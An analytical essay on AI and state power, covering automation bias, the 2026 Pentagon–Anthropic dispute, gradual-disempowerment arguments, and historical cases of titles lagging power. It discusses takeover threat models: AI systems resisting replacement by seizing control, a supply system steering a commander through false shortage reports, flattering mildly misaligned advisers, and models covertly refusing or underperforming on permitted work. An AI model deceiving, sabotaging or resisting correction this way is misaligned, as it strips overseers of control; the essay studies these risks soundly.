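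In an experiment published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify objects in a national security setting with help from an AI or a human adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little about it tended to rely on it too much, but this levelled off among those who knew the most. So an army that gives its officers a one-day course on AI might move them from distrust to over-reliance. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and no lives depended on their answers.

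Evidence from a real war is more alarming but harder to verify. Mishra and colleagues list Israel's Lavender, which marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, among the systems armies have used for precision targeting. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli army disputed the report and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officer's account is right, he had the authority to reject any target but hardly any time to judge whether he should.

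Soldiers don't accept AI automatically. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) quotes a contractor who said the Pentagon's technical staff "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI", which implies that many had been reluctant. The same contractor rated Anthropic's Claude above xAI's Grok because Grok often gave different answers to the same question. One contractor's impression is weak evidence about a whole military, but it suggests that users don't trust all AI systems equally.

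A commander can also lose control by distrusting the system. If she ignores a correct warning about the launcher, the enemy fires it and her plan fails. She needs to know when the system is likely to be wrong, which she can't learn by routinely approving or refusing its recommendations. Kahn is fairly hopeful that armies can teach this, because they can test their equipment and train its users far more strictly than most employers can.

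### Stopping an order and choosing one

Logistics affects whether an army can carry out a command. Plans depend on fuel, vehicles, spare parts and software, so whoever allocates these influences which plans are possible.

Armies have used AI to plan logistics for decades. The United States developed the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool in the late 1980s to plan the transport of people and supplies, and Mishra and colleagues report that it helped with logistics in the war against Iraq in the early 1990s. American generals chose where the army should go and the program worked out how to get it there, and nobody seriously argues that the generals lost control of the war as a result. They also had staff who had planned such movements without the program only a few years earlier.

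A supplier can stop a campaign without being able to direct it. In 1956 Britain and France invaded Egypt to take back the Suez Canal. The United States refused to support the falling pound unless Britain stopped, and Britain agreed to a ceasefire within days. American officials could end the operation, but they could not order a British brigade to advance on a different town.

However, the power to block can become the power to direct, depending on the commander's alternatives. Suppose the minister has four plans, in order of preference: reinforce the south coast, put troops on an island, keep the army in barracks, or reinforce the northern border. The system that runs her supplies favours the north. If it reports that there isn't enough fuel for the coast or the island, she keeps the army in barracks. The system has then blocked her two preferred plans without getting the army sent north.

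If an invasion is likely, keeping the army in barracks becomes the commander's worst option, and the same two reports of a fuel shortage will lead her to send it north. The system can now direct her, with no more power to block than it had before, because doing nothing has become worse for her than acting. Similarly, a drafter can get a more extreme order approved when the minister's fallback is bad.

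She would be better off if the system openly refused to support the first two plans. She could then look for another supplier, overrule the refusal or dismiss the person responsible for it. A false report of a shortage gives her no reason to do any of these things. The ministry should have kept a few experienced quartermasters, partly because they could drive to the depot and measure the fuel.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

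In 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove Anthropic, an AI supplier it had come to rely on. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. By March 2026 Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

The dispute began in late 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance. Hegseth gave the company until the afternoon of 27 February to agree. He also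 warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he thought could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

#### What the government ordered

On 27 February President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. CBS News reports that those systems included ones for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Davies would consider exemptions only for critical work where "no viable alternative exists".

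People who worked on these systems expected the replacement to be slow. One contractor told Military Times that it could take months to recertify systems that ran on Anthropic's products. Joe Saunders, the head of another contractor, thought certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Maven was a particular problem because its developers had built many of its prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reports that Palantir would have to switch to another model and rebuild parts of the software.

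#### What happened

The military took much longer than civilian agencies to stop using Claude. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately, and the Treasury had removed it within a week, but in mid-March military forces were still using it in the war with Iran. Some military staff were delaying the change because they expected the government and Anthropic to settle. Others complied because, as one official told Military Times, "no one wants to end their career over this". That official said staff were doing some of Claude's work, such as searching large data sets, by hand in Excel.

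By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). The 180 days the president had allowed ran out in early September. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the classified work was nearly ready to move. If the Pentagon met the October date, it took about seven months to replace its only classified supplier, which is longer than the president allowed but much shorter than Saunders's estimate.

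The threshold view explains part of this well. Many of the president's and defence secretary's own staff thought their order was foolish, but the staff carried it out because the two men had the right to give it. But while an agency that used Claude as a chatbot could obey within a day or a week, the military needed months because it had built Claude into larger systems. Seven months can be a long time to wait for an order to take full effect during a war.

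#### How much power Anthropic had

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, wrote that it could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examined this claim and ruled for Anthropic on most points in August 2026. By then the government had largely abandoned the claim. Neither side disputed that once the Pentagon had deployed a model, Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" it. The company also could not see what users asked it. The two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

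The Pentagon's use of Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, supports the same conclusion. James Nicolay, a special operations veteran who now runs a company selling AI for national security, recounts press reports of the raid in Diplomatic Courier (2026). An Anthropic employee reportedly asked Palantir afterwards how the military had used Claude, which suggests that Anthropic wasn't directing the operation.

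Anthropic did have some power over future models, because it could train them to refuse certain tasks or decline to supply them. A federal appeals court in Washington accepted that this was a danger and, in September, upheld a separate designation of Anthropic under a different law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law didn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront" restrictions as this kind of risk.

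The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because a supplier that can't switch off a model it has already delivered may still be able to build refusals into future ones. The Pentagon tests each new model before approving it, so it would probably notice if one refused to analyse satellite pictures. A model that did the work slightly badly would be harder to catch, but the government gave the California court no evidence that Anthropic planned anything like that.

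Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. That would have given Anthropic a veto over individual operations of two kinds. Anthropic could have stopped the military from using Claude to run an autonomous attack, but it couldn't have told the military whom to attack instead, and the military could have carried out the operation without Claude.

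In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, given its record in similar cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). But even the California court accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, so a victory for Anthropic wouldn't oblige the military to use Claude again.

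### Depending on a supplier and depending on AI

The Pentagon could replace Anthropic because other companies sold similar models. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon soon after the talks with Anthropic failed. The more suppliers the military can switch between, the less any one of them can block. If it keeps three approved models on its classified networks, a refusal by one company might delay its work by a few days.

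None of this made the Pentagon less dependent on AI. Six days after Hegseth signed the designation of Anthropic, Feinberg called for deeper use of AI across the armed forces in his letter about Maven. The Pentagon was removing one company's model while committing itself for years to the kind of system that model was used in. Mishra and colleagues warn that national security increasingly depends on the business decisions and ethical standards of a few technology companies. Competition between those companies eases that problem, but a commander who can choose among four suppliers may still be unable to plan a campaign without using one of them.

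The staff who went back to Excel are a small example of working without AI. They could still do the job, though the official who described the change thought it was wasteful. They had used Claude for two years at most, so they probably remembered how they had worked before. Officers who join in 2030 may never have searched the data by hand, so they would find the same order much harder to follow.

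The exemptions Davies offered could provide better evidence. A unit that asked for one had to argue that it had no viable alternative to Claude. If most of those units later managed with another company's model, they had depended on having a supplier, but not on Claude in particular. If some could have managed without a model, they had not needed a supplier and had perhaps just liked Claude. The most worrying units would be those that needed a model from some company and had no manual procedure left.

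Switching suppliers also does little to help a commander see what she is missing. If the minister replaces her system with one trained on much the same text, the new one may also rank the customs officer's note about diesel fortieth. Although she will have shown that her army doesn't depend on any one company, she still won't know that her neighbour has stopped selling fuel.

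## The argument that a formal handover only confirms a loss

Advice, drafts, target lists and supply systems can all move control away from people who keep their offices. It doesn't follow that a later handover of formal authority would only confirm the loss. That conclusion needs four premises, which no single writer sets out in full:

1. Control lies in achieving one's aims, and holding a title doesn't guarantee it.
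2. Reliance on AI moves control without any legislation, because each step pays for whoever takes it.
3. Past some point, people lack the skills, institutions or leverage to take control back.
4. States change titles late, to match what already happens in practice.

Between them, Kokotajlo, Christiano, and Kulveit and colleagues defend the claims about control, reliance and recovery. Hardly anyone defends the claim about titles, although a formal handover can be a lagging indicator only if that claim is true.

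### Authority that achieves nothing

In an interview on an AI safety podcast (Filan, 2021), Christiano compared humanity's likely position to that of a very rich person who has the money on paper but whose instructions to her subordinates have no effect. She can't find out whom to ask or blame. *What failure looks like* describes a military version, in which leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it. The leaders may respond strongly at once, but that response can fail in the same way.

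Much of the argument depends on that last detail. A minister can normally deal with a disobedient general by sending the police or another general. If AI systems also run the police and the other general's troops, she is still entitled to obedience but has nobody to enforce it.

The premise that a title doesn't guarantee control follows from the definition of control, so it is hard to dispute. But it doesn't follow that a title adds nothing to control. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the right to decide becomes worthless only if the minister never understands a decision or never disagrees with the system. A handover would therefore be a mere formality only where the minister already relied very heavily on the system.

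### Why each step pays

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have served people tolerably well partly because people vote and partly because governments need their work. *Position*, the version of their paper for a machine-learning conference, gives the example of a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits. Such a state would have little incentive to represent citizens whose labour no longer funds it.

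This state could exist without any office being abolished. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a critical essay, quotes a passage in which Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still ostensibly make the decisions, while AI systems advise them on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

Nobody has to force the politicians to do this. In its account of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours points out that early adopters of AI gain power from it. A politician with a good AI adviser wins elections, so her rivals get one too. Officials might find only later that they don't understand the systems running public services well enough to change them. By then, a politician who wants to go back to human advisers has to compete with rivals who still use AI, and *Position* predicts that those who resist will eventually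 lose their places to those who give in.

A simple game shows the pressure. Two neighbouring states each decide whether their defence ministries will keep checking AI drafts by hand or rely on them. A state that relies on AI moves faster, which gives it an advantage if the other is still checking. If both rely on AI, neither has the advantage and both have lost some control. In each cell of this table, the first number is what state A gets and the second is what state B gets:

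| | B keeps checking | B relies on AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps checking** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A relies on AI** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B each gain a point by relying on AI, whatever the other does, so both rely on it and end up with 2 points each when they could have had 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that only a few states and companies lead in AI, that they will deal with each other repeatedly, and that AI could help them reach agreements. In a repeated game, each state can threaten to permanently stop checking if the other stops. With these numbers, the threat is enough to keep both checking if each state thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the game will continue for another year.

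But that assumes each state can see within a year what the other has done, and it is hard to observe what a foreign minister reads. If cheating takes five years to detect, the chance of continuing from one year to the next has to be at least 87 per cent to deter it. A government that faces an election every four years, with an even chance of losing each one, has about an 84 per cent chance of surviving each year, so it would cheat if it cared only about its own time in office.

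#### Delegation to a faithful system

Even if each step toward relying on AI is worthwhile, reliance may not shift control from people to AI. A minister who follows a faithful adviser still gets what she wants. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to aligned AI, meaning AI that tries to do what people want, could increase people's effective control, since the AI would be more competent than they are. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone doesn't disempower anybody, since people may keep effective decision rights, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

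In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people could lose control even if no AI system disobeyed or misunderstood them, because owners who let their systems act alone would outcompete owners who insisted on approving each step. Two armies' systems might each respond within seconds to the other's movements, as their ministers wished, and produce a crisis that neither minister wanted. Neither could slow her system down without putting her own side at a disadvantage.

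It also matters whom a faithful system serves. If it serves "the state" in general, ministers may end up approving whatever it concludes the state needs. If it serves the president personally, he gains power that he once had to share with officials, soldiers and legislators who could refuse him. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a guess that, if AI is aligned, a scenario in which all humans lose power is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among humans, as in the second case, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The text consists of rough notes written after a couple of days' reading, so the figure deserves little weight.

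The reasoning behind it is harder to dismiss. If officials can get truthful advice from AI systems that obey them, it is unclear why they would let themselves gradually lose power, since their formal authority would still decide whom the systems obeyed. For reliance on AI to leave a minister with a title but no power, her systems probably have to be at least a little unfaithful, or competition has to be strong enough to override what she wants. Unfaithful systems needn't be plotting. The essay accepts that mildly misaligned systems could flatter their users and play down long-term dangers, and that people could come to prefer them.

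### Whether people could take control back

Kokotajlo wrote his essay partly for people planning careers in reducing the risks from AI, who need to know when their work would come too late. He gives three examples in which it might already be too late although no AI has political control:

- A developer still keeps a superhuman AI system confined, but nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and a rival will soon release its own.
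- Less capable AI systems have spread through the economy, and they make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow progress or keep AI out of positions of power.
- AI persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

Only the example about the economy involves the kind of reliance that gradually replaces a ministry's staff. In the first example, the minister may read every report herself and command an army that obeys her, but she can't stop a foreign company from releasing its system. The examples give good reason to think that anyone waiting for an AI to take political control will act too late, but much less reason to think that control passes through advice and drafting.

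#### Whether there is a date at all

One critic of Kokotajlo's essay replied that influence declines continuously, so any single date is an approximation. The critic added that the date depends on what people are able to do. Kokotajlo largely agreed, and said he meant the time when most of whatever influence people have now is gone.

The defence ministry's quartermasters show how influence could decline smoothly and still run out. Suppose the ministry needs 100 of them to run its supplies by hand, and each can train one recruit a year, so their number can double annually. The time it takes to recover is:

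years = log₂(100 ÷ quartermasters left)

| Quartermasters left | Years to get back to 100 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 |
| 25 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 6.6 |
| 0 | no recovery by this method |

If the ministry will get two years' warning of a war, 25 quartermasters is the smallest number from which it can be ready in time. With four years' warning, it could let the number fall to about six. The point of no return therefore depends on the warning time, as the critic would expect. Unlike a fall below 25, the departure of the last quartermaster means the ministry has to find teachers somewhere else.

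The start of the decline is also hard to date. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay by a self-described newcomer to AI safety, argues that Kulveit and colleagues assume healthier institutions than exist. It cites Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's study of 1,779 American policy issues between 1981 and 2002, which found that majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. If that is right, ordinary Americans already had little control over policy to lose. The study doesn't show that their government had lost control of the army, so it matters more for democracy in general than for the minister.

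#### What the evidence for irreversibility is

*Position* calls the potential loss "effectively irreversible", and the argument depends heavily on that claim. If ministries could easily win back control, a formal handover would be a useful warning even if it came late.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to show how a loss could become permanent. In Sahoo's account, governments keep moving money and analysts from long-term work to visible crises, until too few people are left who can challenge an AI system's decisions. Once human capacity falls below a critical level, rebuilding it would mean taking money from crisis response and from AI systems that work better, which Sahoo argues a rational institution wouldn't do. In the simulations, capacity falls to this level in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards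 such as procedures for contesting AI decisions.

These numbers come from a model of future governments that run on artificial general intelligence, not from measurements of any real ministry. The claim that no rational institution would pay to rebuild lost skills is also too strong, because some have. The United States Navy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars once satellite navigation seemed good enough, but its academy brought the subject back in 2015, partly because of fears of cyberattacks. The Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it, helped.

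A harder case was Fogbank, a secret material in American nuclear warheads. When the government needed more of it in the 2000s, it found that it had kept few records of how to make it and that almost all the experts had left. It eventually succeeded, after delays and many millions of dollars in extra costs, so even losing almost all its expertise wasn't permanent.

But nothing opposed either of these recoveries. Christiano gave Filan two reasons why it would be hard to stop delegating to AI. One was that people would have no comparably efficient alternative. The other was that the AI systems could prevent people from stopping, because by then the systems might have "grabbed the machinery" by which people could have chosen someone else. The navy and the warhead makers faced a mild version of the first problem but not the second. I know of no historical case of the second, since no earlier tool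 could resist its own replacement.

Lost skills usually make recovery slow and expensive. Resistance by AI systems could make it impossible, but only if those systems have aims of their own. Competition is an obstacle somewhere between these two in severity. *What failure looks like* predicts that some states might "really put on the brakes" and then fall behind economically and militarily. A country at peace with its neighbours might accept falling behind for years, but a country at war probably couldn't.

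People might also resist before any of this happens. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues model only feedback that makes the loss worse. Workers who expect AI to replace them may organise, and politicians may win votes by promising to stop it. People can act on expectations alone, as when a rumour leads customers to withdraw their money from a sound bank. A movement against AI in government could therefore succeed while ministries still had most of their staff.

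This criticism is a little unfair to *Position*, which considers whether people would notice and coordinate. It argues that they might not, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Jedlička uses historical comparisons mainly as illustrations, so neither side has measured how strong the resistance would be. Sienicki and Sienicki usefully insist that each step towards a permanent loss needs its own evidence. By that rule, a ministry's heavy use of AI doesn't show that it couldn't stop using it.

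### Whether titles change late

The claim about titles is the weakest of the four, and most writers who defend the other three don't make it. In *What failure looks like*, leaders keep their nominal authority. In Sahoo's future, people still vote and governments still pass budgets. Both accounts describe a loss of control with no formal handover before or after it.

A formal handover would be a poor indicator even if it came after the real loss, because it might never happen, whereas a lagging indicator such as unemployment does eventually change. The publicity appointments in Albania and Kazakhstan show that a title can also come before any real power.

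In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 40 lose effective control to AI over twenty years, and 10 of those later make the arrangement official. The other 60 keep control, but 6 of them appoint an AI system to high office for publicity. An observer who tracked only formal handovers would count 16, including 6 false alarms, and would miss 30 of the 40 real losses.

A large share of losses could well never become official, because whoever holds the real power can gain by leaving the formal ruler in place. People go on obeying the ruler out of habit, the ruler takes the blame for failures, and rivals have no obvious usurper to unite against. Japan's shoguns governed for most of seven centuries without taking the emperor's title, although in 1868 their opponents used the emperor's authority against them. An AI system with aims of its own would have similar reasons to leave the minister in office.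 Officials who were happy with a faithful system would too, since voters might dislike a computer commanding the army.

### The mayors of the palace

A title did catch up with practice in the well-known case of the Franks, who ruled much of what is now France and western Germany. Their kings came from the Merovingian family. An official called the mayor of the palace ran the royal household, and during the seventh century the mayors also came to lead armies and influence who received royal land.

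One mayor, Grimoald, tried to make his family royal too early, and his power wasn't enough. He had been the most powerful man in the eastern kingdom for over a decade when its king, Sigebert III, died in about 656. Grimoald sent the king's young son to Ireland and put his own son on the throne under the Merovingian name Childebert. The sources disagree about the dates, but within about six years rival Franks had executed Grimoald and a Merovingian was king again.

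His nephew, Pepin of Herstal, won control of the whole kingdom at the battle of Tertry in 687 but left the Merovingians on the throne. After the king died in 737, Pepin's son Charles Martel ruled without a king until his own death in 741. Charles's sons then faced rebellions, and in 743 they made another Merovingian, Childeric III, king. In 751 one of those sons, Pepin the Short, sent Childeric to a monastery and took the crown himself.

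According to the Frankish royal annals, Pepin had first asked the pope whether it was good that the Franks had kings without royal power. The pope replied that it was better for the man who had the power to be called king. His reply is almost exactly the claim that titles change late to match practice. Counting from Tertry, the title lagged behind the power by 64 years, and anyone waiting for a new dynasty would have missed two generations of rule by the mayors.

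But the annals came from the court of Pepin's descendants, who wanted the old kings to look useless, and some historians doubt that the exchange took place. Surviving legal records suggest the kings kept some power for longer. In about 710, more than twenty years after Tertry, King Childebert III's court ruled against Pepin of Herstal's son in a dispute over market tolls, which cost the mayor's family money.

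The crown was also more than a label for whoever was in charge. Otherwise, Charles's sons would have had no reason to restore a king after six years without one. They probably hoped that rebels would find it harder to defy orders given in a Merovingian's name. Grimoald's failure also suggests that the crown mattered. The case is therefore much stronger evidence that formal authority can change hands late than that the change makes no difference.

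The comparison with AI fails in several ways. The mayors eventually died, and they depended on armed followers who could change sides. When Pepin of Herstal died in 714, his family nearly lost its power in a civil war. An AI system needn't die, and its operators can copy it. The Franks also kept the skills of government, since many nobles could have led an army or run a palace. They replaced one human ruler with another, and in 987 the nobles chose a king from yet another family.

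The mayors also had a motive that AI might lack. Pepin wanted a crown that his sons could inherit. An AI system that already got its way would have no obvious use for a formal title, so a formal handover like the one in 751 might never happen.

### Three routes to a loss of control

The argument is strongest for gradual reliance on AI, the case it was made for. A ministry loses its staff, then its alternatives to the AI systems, and perhaps much later its formal authority. If the systems don't fully carry out the ministry's instructions and the ministry can't rebuild its own capacity in time, a formal handover would come after the ministry had lost control, or not at all.

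AI could also seize control suddenly, without anyone granting it authority. *What failure looks like* describes a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack in which several automated systems fail together, leaving powerful systems that people can't remove. In 2026 AI agents reached external computer systems without authorisation. In a seizure, the date of a formal handover is irrelevant because there may never be one. Earlier reliance on AI still affects how much a seizure could achieve. Christiano told Filan that, unless people were really careful, AI systems would end up running most of the militaries that mattered.

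A ruler could also put an AI system in command deliberately, in which case the handover wouldn't merely confirm an earlier loss of control. For example, a president who fears a coup and no longer trusts his officers to fire on protesters could decree that an AI system will command the palace guard, and dismiss anyone who objects. He need not have relied on the system for long beforehand. The decree may move real control on the day he signs it, because the treasury will start paying for the new guard and the remaining soldiers will know whose orders are lawful.

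At first, control moves from the officers to the president, who can still dismiss the system. That could change if he makes the appointment permanent to stop his successors from undoing it, or if he dies without telling anyone how to shut the system down. His successor would then take office without knowing whether the system guarding the palace would let her in.

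## The argument that formal authority is the decisive threshold

When the frightened president puts an AI system in command of his palace guard, his decree transfers real control because the treasury and the soldiers act on it. The threshold view holds that all government works this way. A ruler needs thousands of people to carry out his orders, and each of them wants to know that the others will do the same. The law settles whose orders count. While it names a human, people can safely help her dismiss an AI system, cut off its funding or switch it off, but once it names the system, anyone who tries this will struggle to find others to join. If engineers build AI systems to obey whoever lawfully commands them, those systems will also obey whoever holds the title.

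### Why rulers depend on opinion

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, asked how a few people manage to govern so many. Because the governed always have more force than their governors, he concluded that all governments, even despotic ones, rest on opinion alone. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but his own guards had to believe that he had a right to rule or that they were better off if he did.

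Hume argued that even rule by fear depends on opinion, because a tyrant's own physical strength can't reach very far. The rest of his power must come from what people think, or from what they suppose other people think. If every guard secretly hates the tyrant but believes the rest are loyal, none of them will act against him.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh found the same problem among soldiers. His book *Seizing Power* covers coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and looks closely at seven in Ghana. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do what the others are doing, rather than a battle won by the stronger side or an election won by the more popular one. Plotters therefore try to seize the main radio station and persuade the army that hardly anybody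 is resisting. In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh explained that a broadcast works because each listener knows that everybody else has heard it, which isn't true of a tweet.

A review in Australian Outlook notes that coups by senior officers succeed much more often than coups by junior ones. The threshold view can explain this, since soldiers are more likely to believe that the army has changed sides when a general announces it than when a sergeant does. But generals also command more troops and know more of the other officers, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of formal rank.

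In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz points out that the Soviet coup of August 1991 failed despite the support of all the high-level officers, and that the Turkish coup of 2016 failed even though the plotters captured the state broadcaster. She suspects that soldiers' prior views about whether the government is legitimate may decide whether a coup's message persuades them. In both countries, an elected president publicly called the coup illegal. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, spoke from the top of a tank, and President Erdoğan spoke through a television presenter's phone.

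That partly supports the threshold view. But Mikhail Gorbachev regained the highest Soviet office after three days, only to resign in December, when hardly any of the Soviet Union was left to govern. The office gave him little power once people stopped believing in the state that had granted it.

Hume also thought a class of people could own much of a country's property for ages without governing it, as long as the constitution gave them no share of power, because they would have no pretext for claiming any. If it gave them even a small share, they could gradually expand it, as the House of Commons had done. By this reasoning, AI systems could run most of an economy and still stay out of government, while a single vote on a board might help them gain more power. But the Commons had the country's wealth behind it, and SKAI, the system with a vote on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth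 fund, has no comparable backing. Hume's point supports the threshold view's emphasis on legal grants of power, but it suggests that the first small grant may matter more than the final one.

### How a legal title coordinates people

Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, show how law could coordinate people even without police. In their model, a seller deals repeatedly with two buyers and can cheat either of them. A buyer can punish the seller only by refusing to trade for a while. One buyer's boycott costs the seller too little to stop the cheating, but a boycott by both is enough. But the buyers have different ideas about what counts as cheating, and neither will bear the cost of a boycott unless she expects the other to join.

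A public institution can solve this problem by labelling each act as lawful or unlawful. This works only if each buyer knows the label and knows that the other is relying on it too. Hadfield and Weingast say the same model can describe citizens who want to restrain a sovereign.

It can also describe the defence ministry. Suppose two officers each hold one of the two keys that shut down the AI system running the army, and the minister orders them to use the keys. If both obey, the system stops and each officer gains 4. If only one obeys, the system keeps running and she pays a penalty. Doing nothing earns her 0. She should turn her key if:

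chance that the other officer turns his > penalty ÷ (penalty + 4)

The penalty depends on whom the law recognises as commander:

| Lawful commander | Penalty for acting alone | Confidence she needs in the other officer |
|---|---|---|
| The minister | 1 (a missed promotion) | 20% |
| Disputed | 6 (dismissal, if the minister loses) | 60% |
| The AI system | 16 (prison for mutiny) | 80% |

The officers' courage and their opinion of the system are the same in every row. I chose the penalties for illustration, but a heavier penalty always raises the confidence an officer needs. The law also affects how confident she can be, because the other officer is making the same calculation about her.

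Larger groups find it much harder to act together. Suppose ten officers must all act and each decides independently. Under the lightest penalty, an officer needs to think that each of the other nine is about 84 per cent likely to act, and under the heaviest, about 98 per cent. In few armies could officers be that sure of each other by guessing, even if the law supported them. Giving the order publicly helps because the officers no longer decide independently. Hadfield and Weingast likewise conclude that a legal order can tolerate only a little uncertainty about what the law requires.

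Venezuela's presidency was in dispute in 2019. More than fifty countries recognised Juan Guaidó as interim president, but when he called on the armed forces to abandon Nicolás Maduro, few soldiers did. In GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó's coup failed*, Singh partly blamed Guaidó's announcement, made on Twitter at about five in the morning. But even soldiers who read it still had to choose between two men claiming to be president, and Maduro was paying them.

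Hadfield and Weingast warn that formal institutions and a legal code aren't enough by themselves, because the people whose help is essential to enforcement must prefer the legal order to disorder. They add in a footnote that the law has to protect those people's interests, but not necessarily everyone's. A government that needs citizens to serve as soldiers and police has to offer them a legal order worth defending, but it may not have to if AI can do those jobs.

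Their model also requires someone to have the final say on what the law is. Officials who ask an AI system which orders are lawful have given it some of that role. If it told the two officers that the minister's order was invalid, they might not use their keys, even though the law still named her as commander.

### Two dictators and an emperor

Threshold theorists claim that people can remove whoever really governs as long as someone else holds the higher title. Victor Emmanuel III, for example, was king of Italy throughout Benito Mussolini's dictatorship. The constitution of 1848 let him appoint and dismiss ministers, but he allowed Mussolini to govern much as he liked for almost twenty-one years.

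In July 1943 the Allies landed in Sicily and bombed Rome. On the night of 24 July, nineteen of the twenty-eight men present at the Grand Council of Fascism voted to ask the king to take back command of the armed forces. The next afternoon the king told Mussolini that Marshal Pietro Badoglio would replace him, and military police arrested Mussolini as he left. The radio announced the change that evening. Mussolini's party militia, which had an armoured division near Rome, did nothing.

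The king thus used a title that had looked decorative for two decades to end a dictatorship in an afternoon. The police, the army and most of Mussolini's own colleagues could treat the arrest as lawful. But the title alone didn't lead the king to act. He could have dismissed Mussolini in 1924, after fascists murdered the opposition deputy Giacomo Matteotti, and chose not to. He acted only when Italy was plainly losing the war and he could count on the generals.

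Germany had a similar office until August 1934. President Paul von Hindenburg could dismiss his chancellor, Adolf Hitler. On 1 August, with Hindenburg dying, Hitler's cabinet adopted a law merging the presidency with the chancellorship, and Hindenburg died the next day. The armed forces then swore an oath to Hitler by name. With the two offices merged, nobody could lawfully dismiss him.

Officers who later wanted to remove Hitler had to break the law, and some planned to kill him. Claus von Stauffenberg's bomb failed to kill him on 20 July 1944, but the plotters told the army that he was dead and used an official emergency plan to send troops into central Berlin. Major Otto Ernst Remer obeyed, and his battalion sealed off the government quarter. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, then put Remer on the telephone to Hitler, who ordered him to crush the revolt. The battalion served both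 sides within a few hours, and Remer apparently believed both times that he was obeying his lawful superiors.

The contrast with Italy is suggestive, but the offices weren't the only difference. Hitler's secret police and SS were far more formidable than Mussolini's militia, and many more German officers were still committed to the regime. By the time the law of August 1934 merged the offices, Hitler had already been able to make laws without parliament for more than a year, had banned the other parties, and had sent men to murder dozens of his rivals. So someone who sees formal authority as a lagging indicator could call the merger a formality.

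Hitler's takeover of the presidency in August 1934 was probably more than a formality. According to several historians, Hindenburg threatened that June to declare martial law and put the army in charge, which helped push Hitler to act against the leaders of his own stormtroopers. If they are right, the president's office still constrained Hitler a few weeks before he absorbed it. A formal change can come late and still remove the last lawful way to reverse the changes before it.

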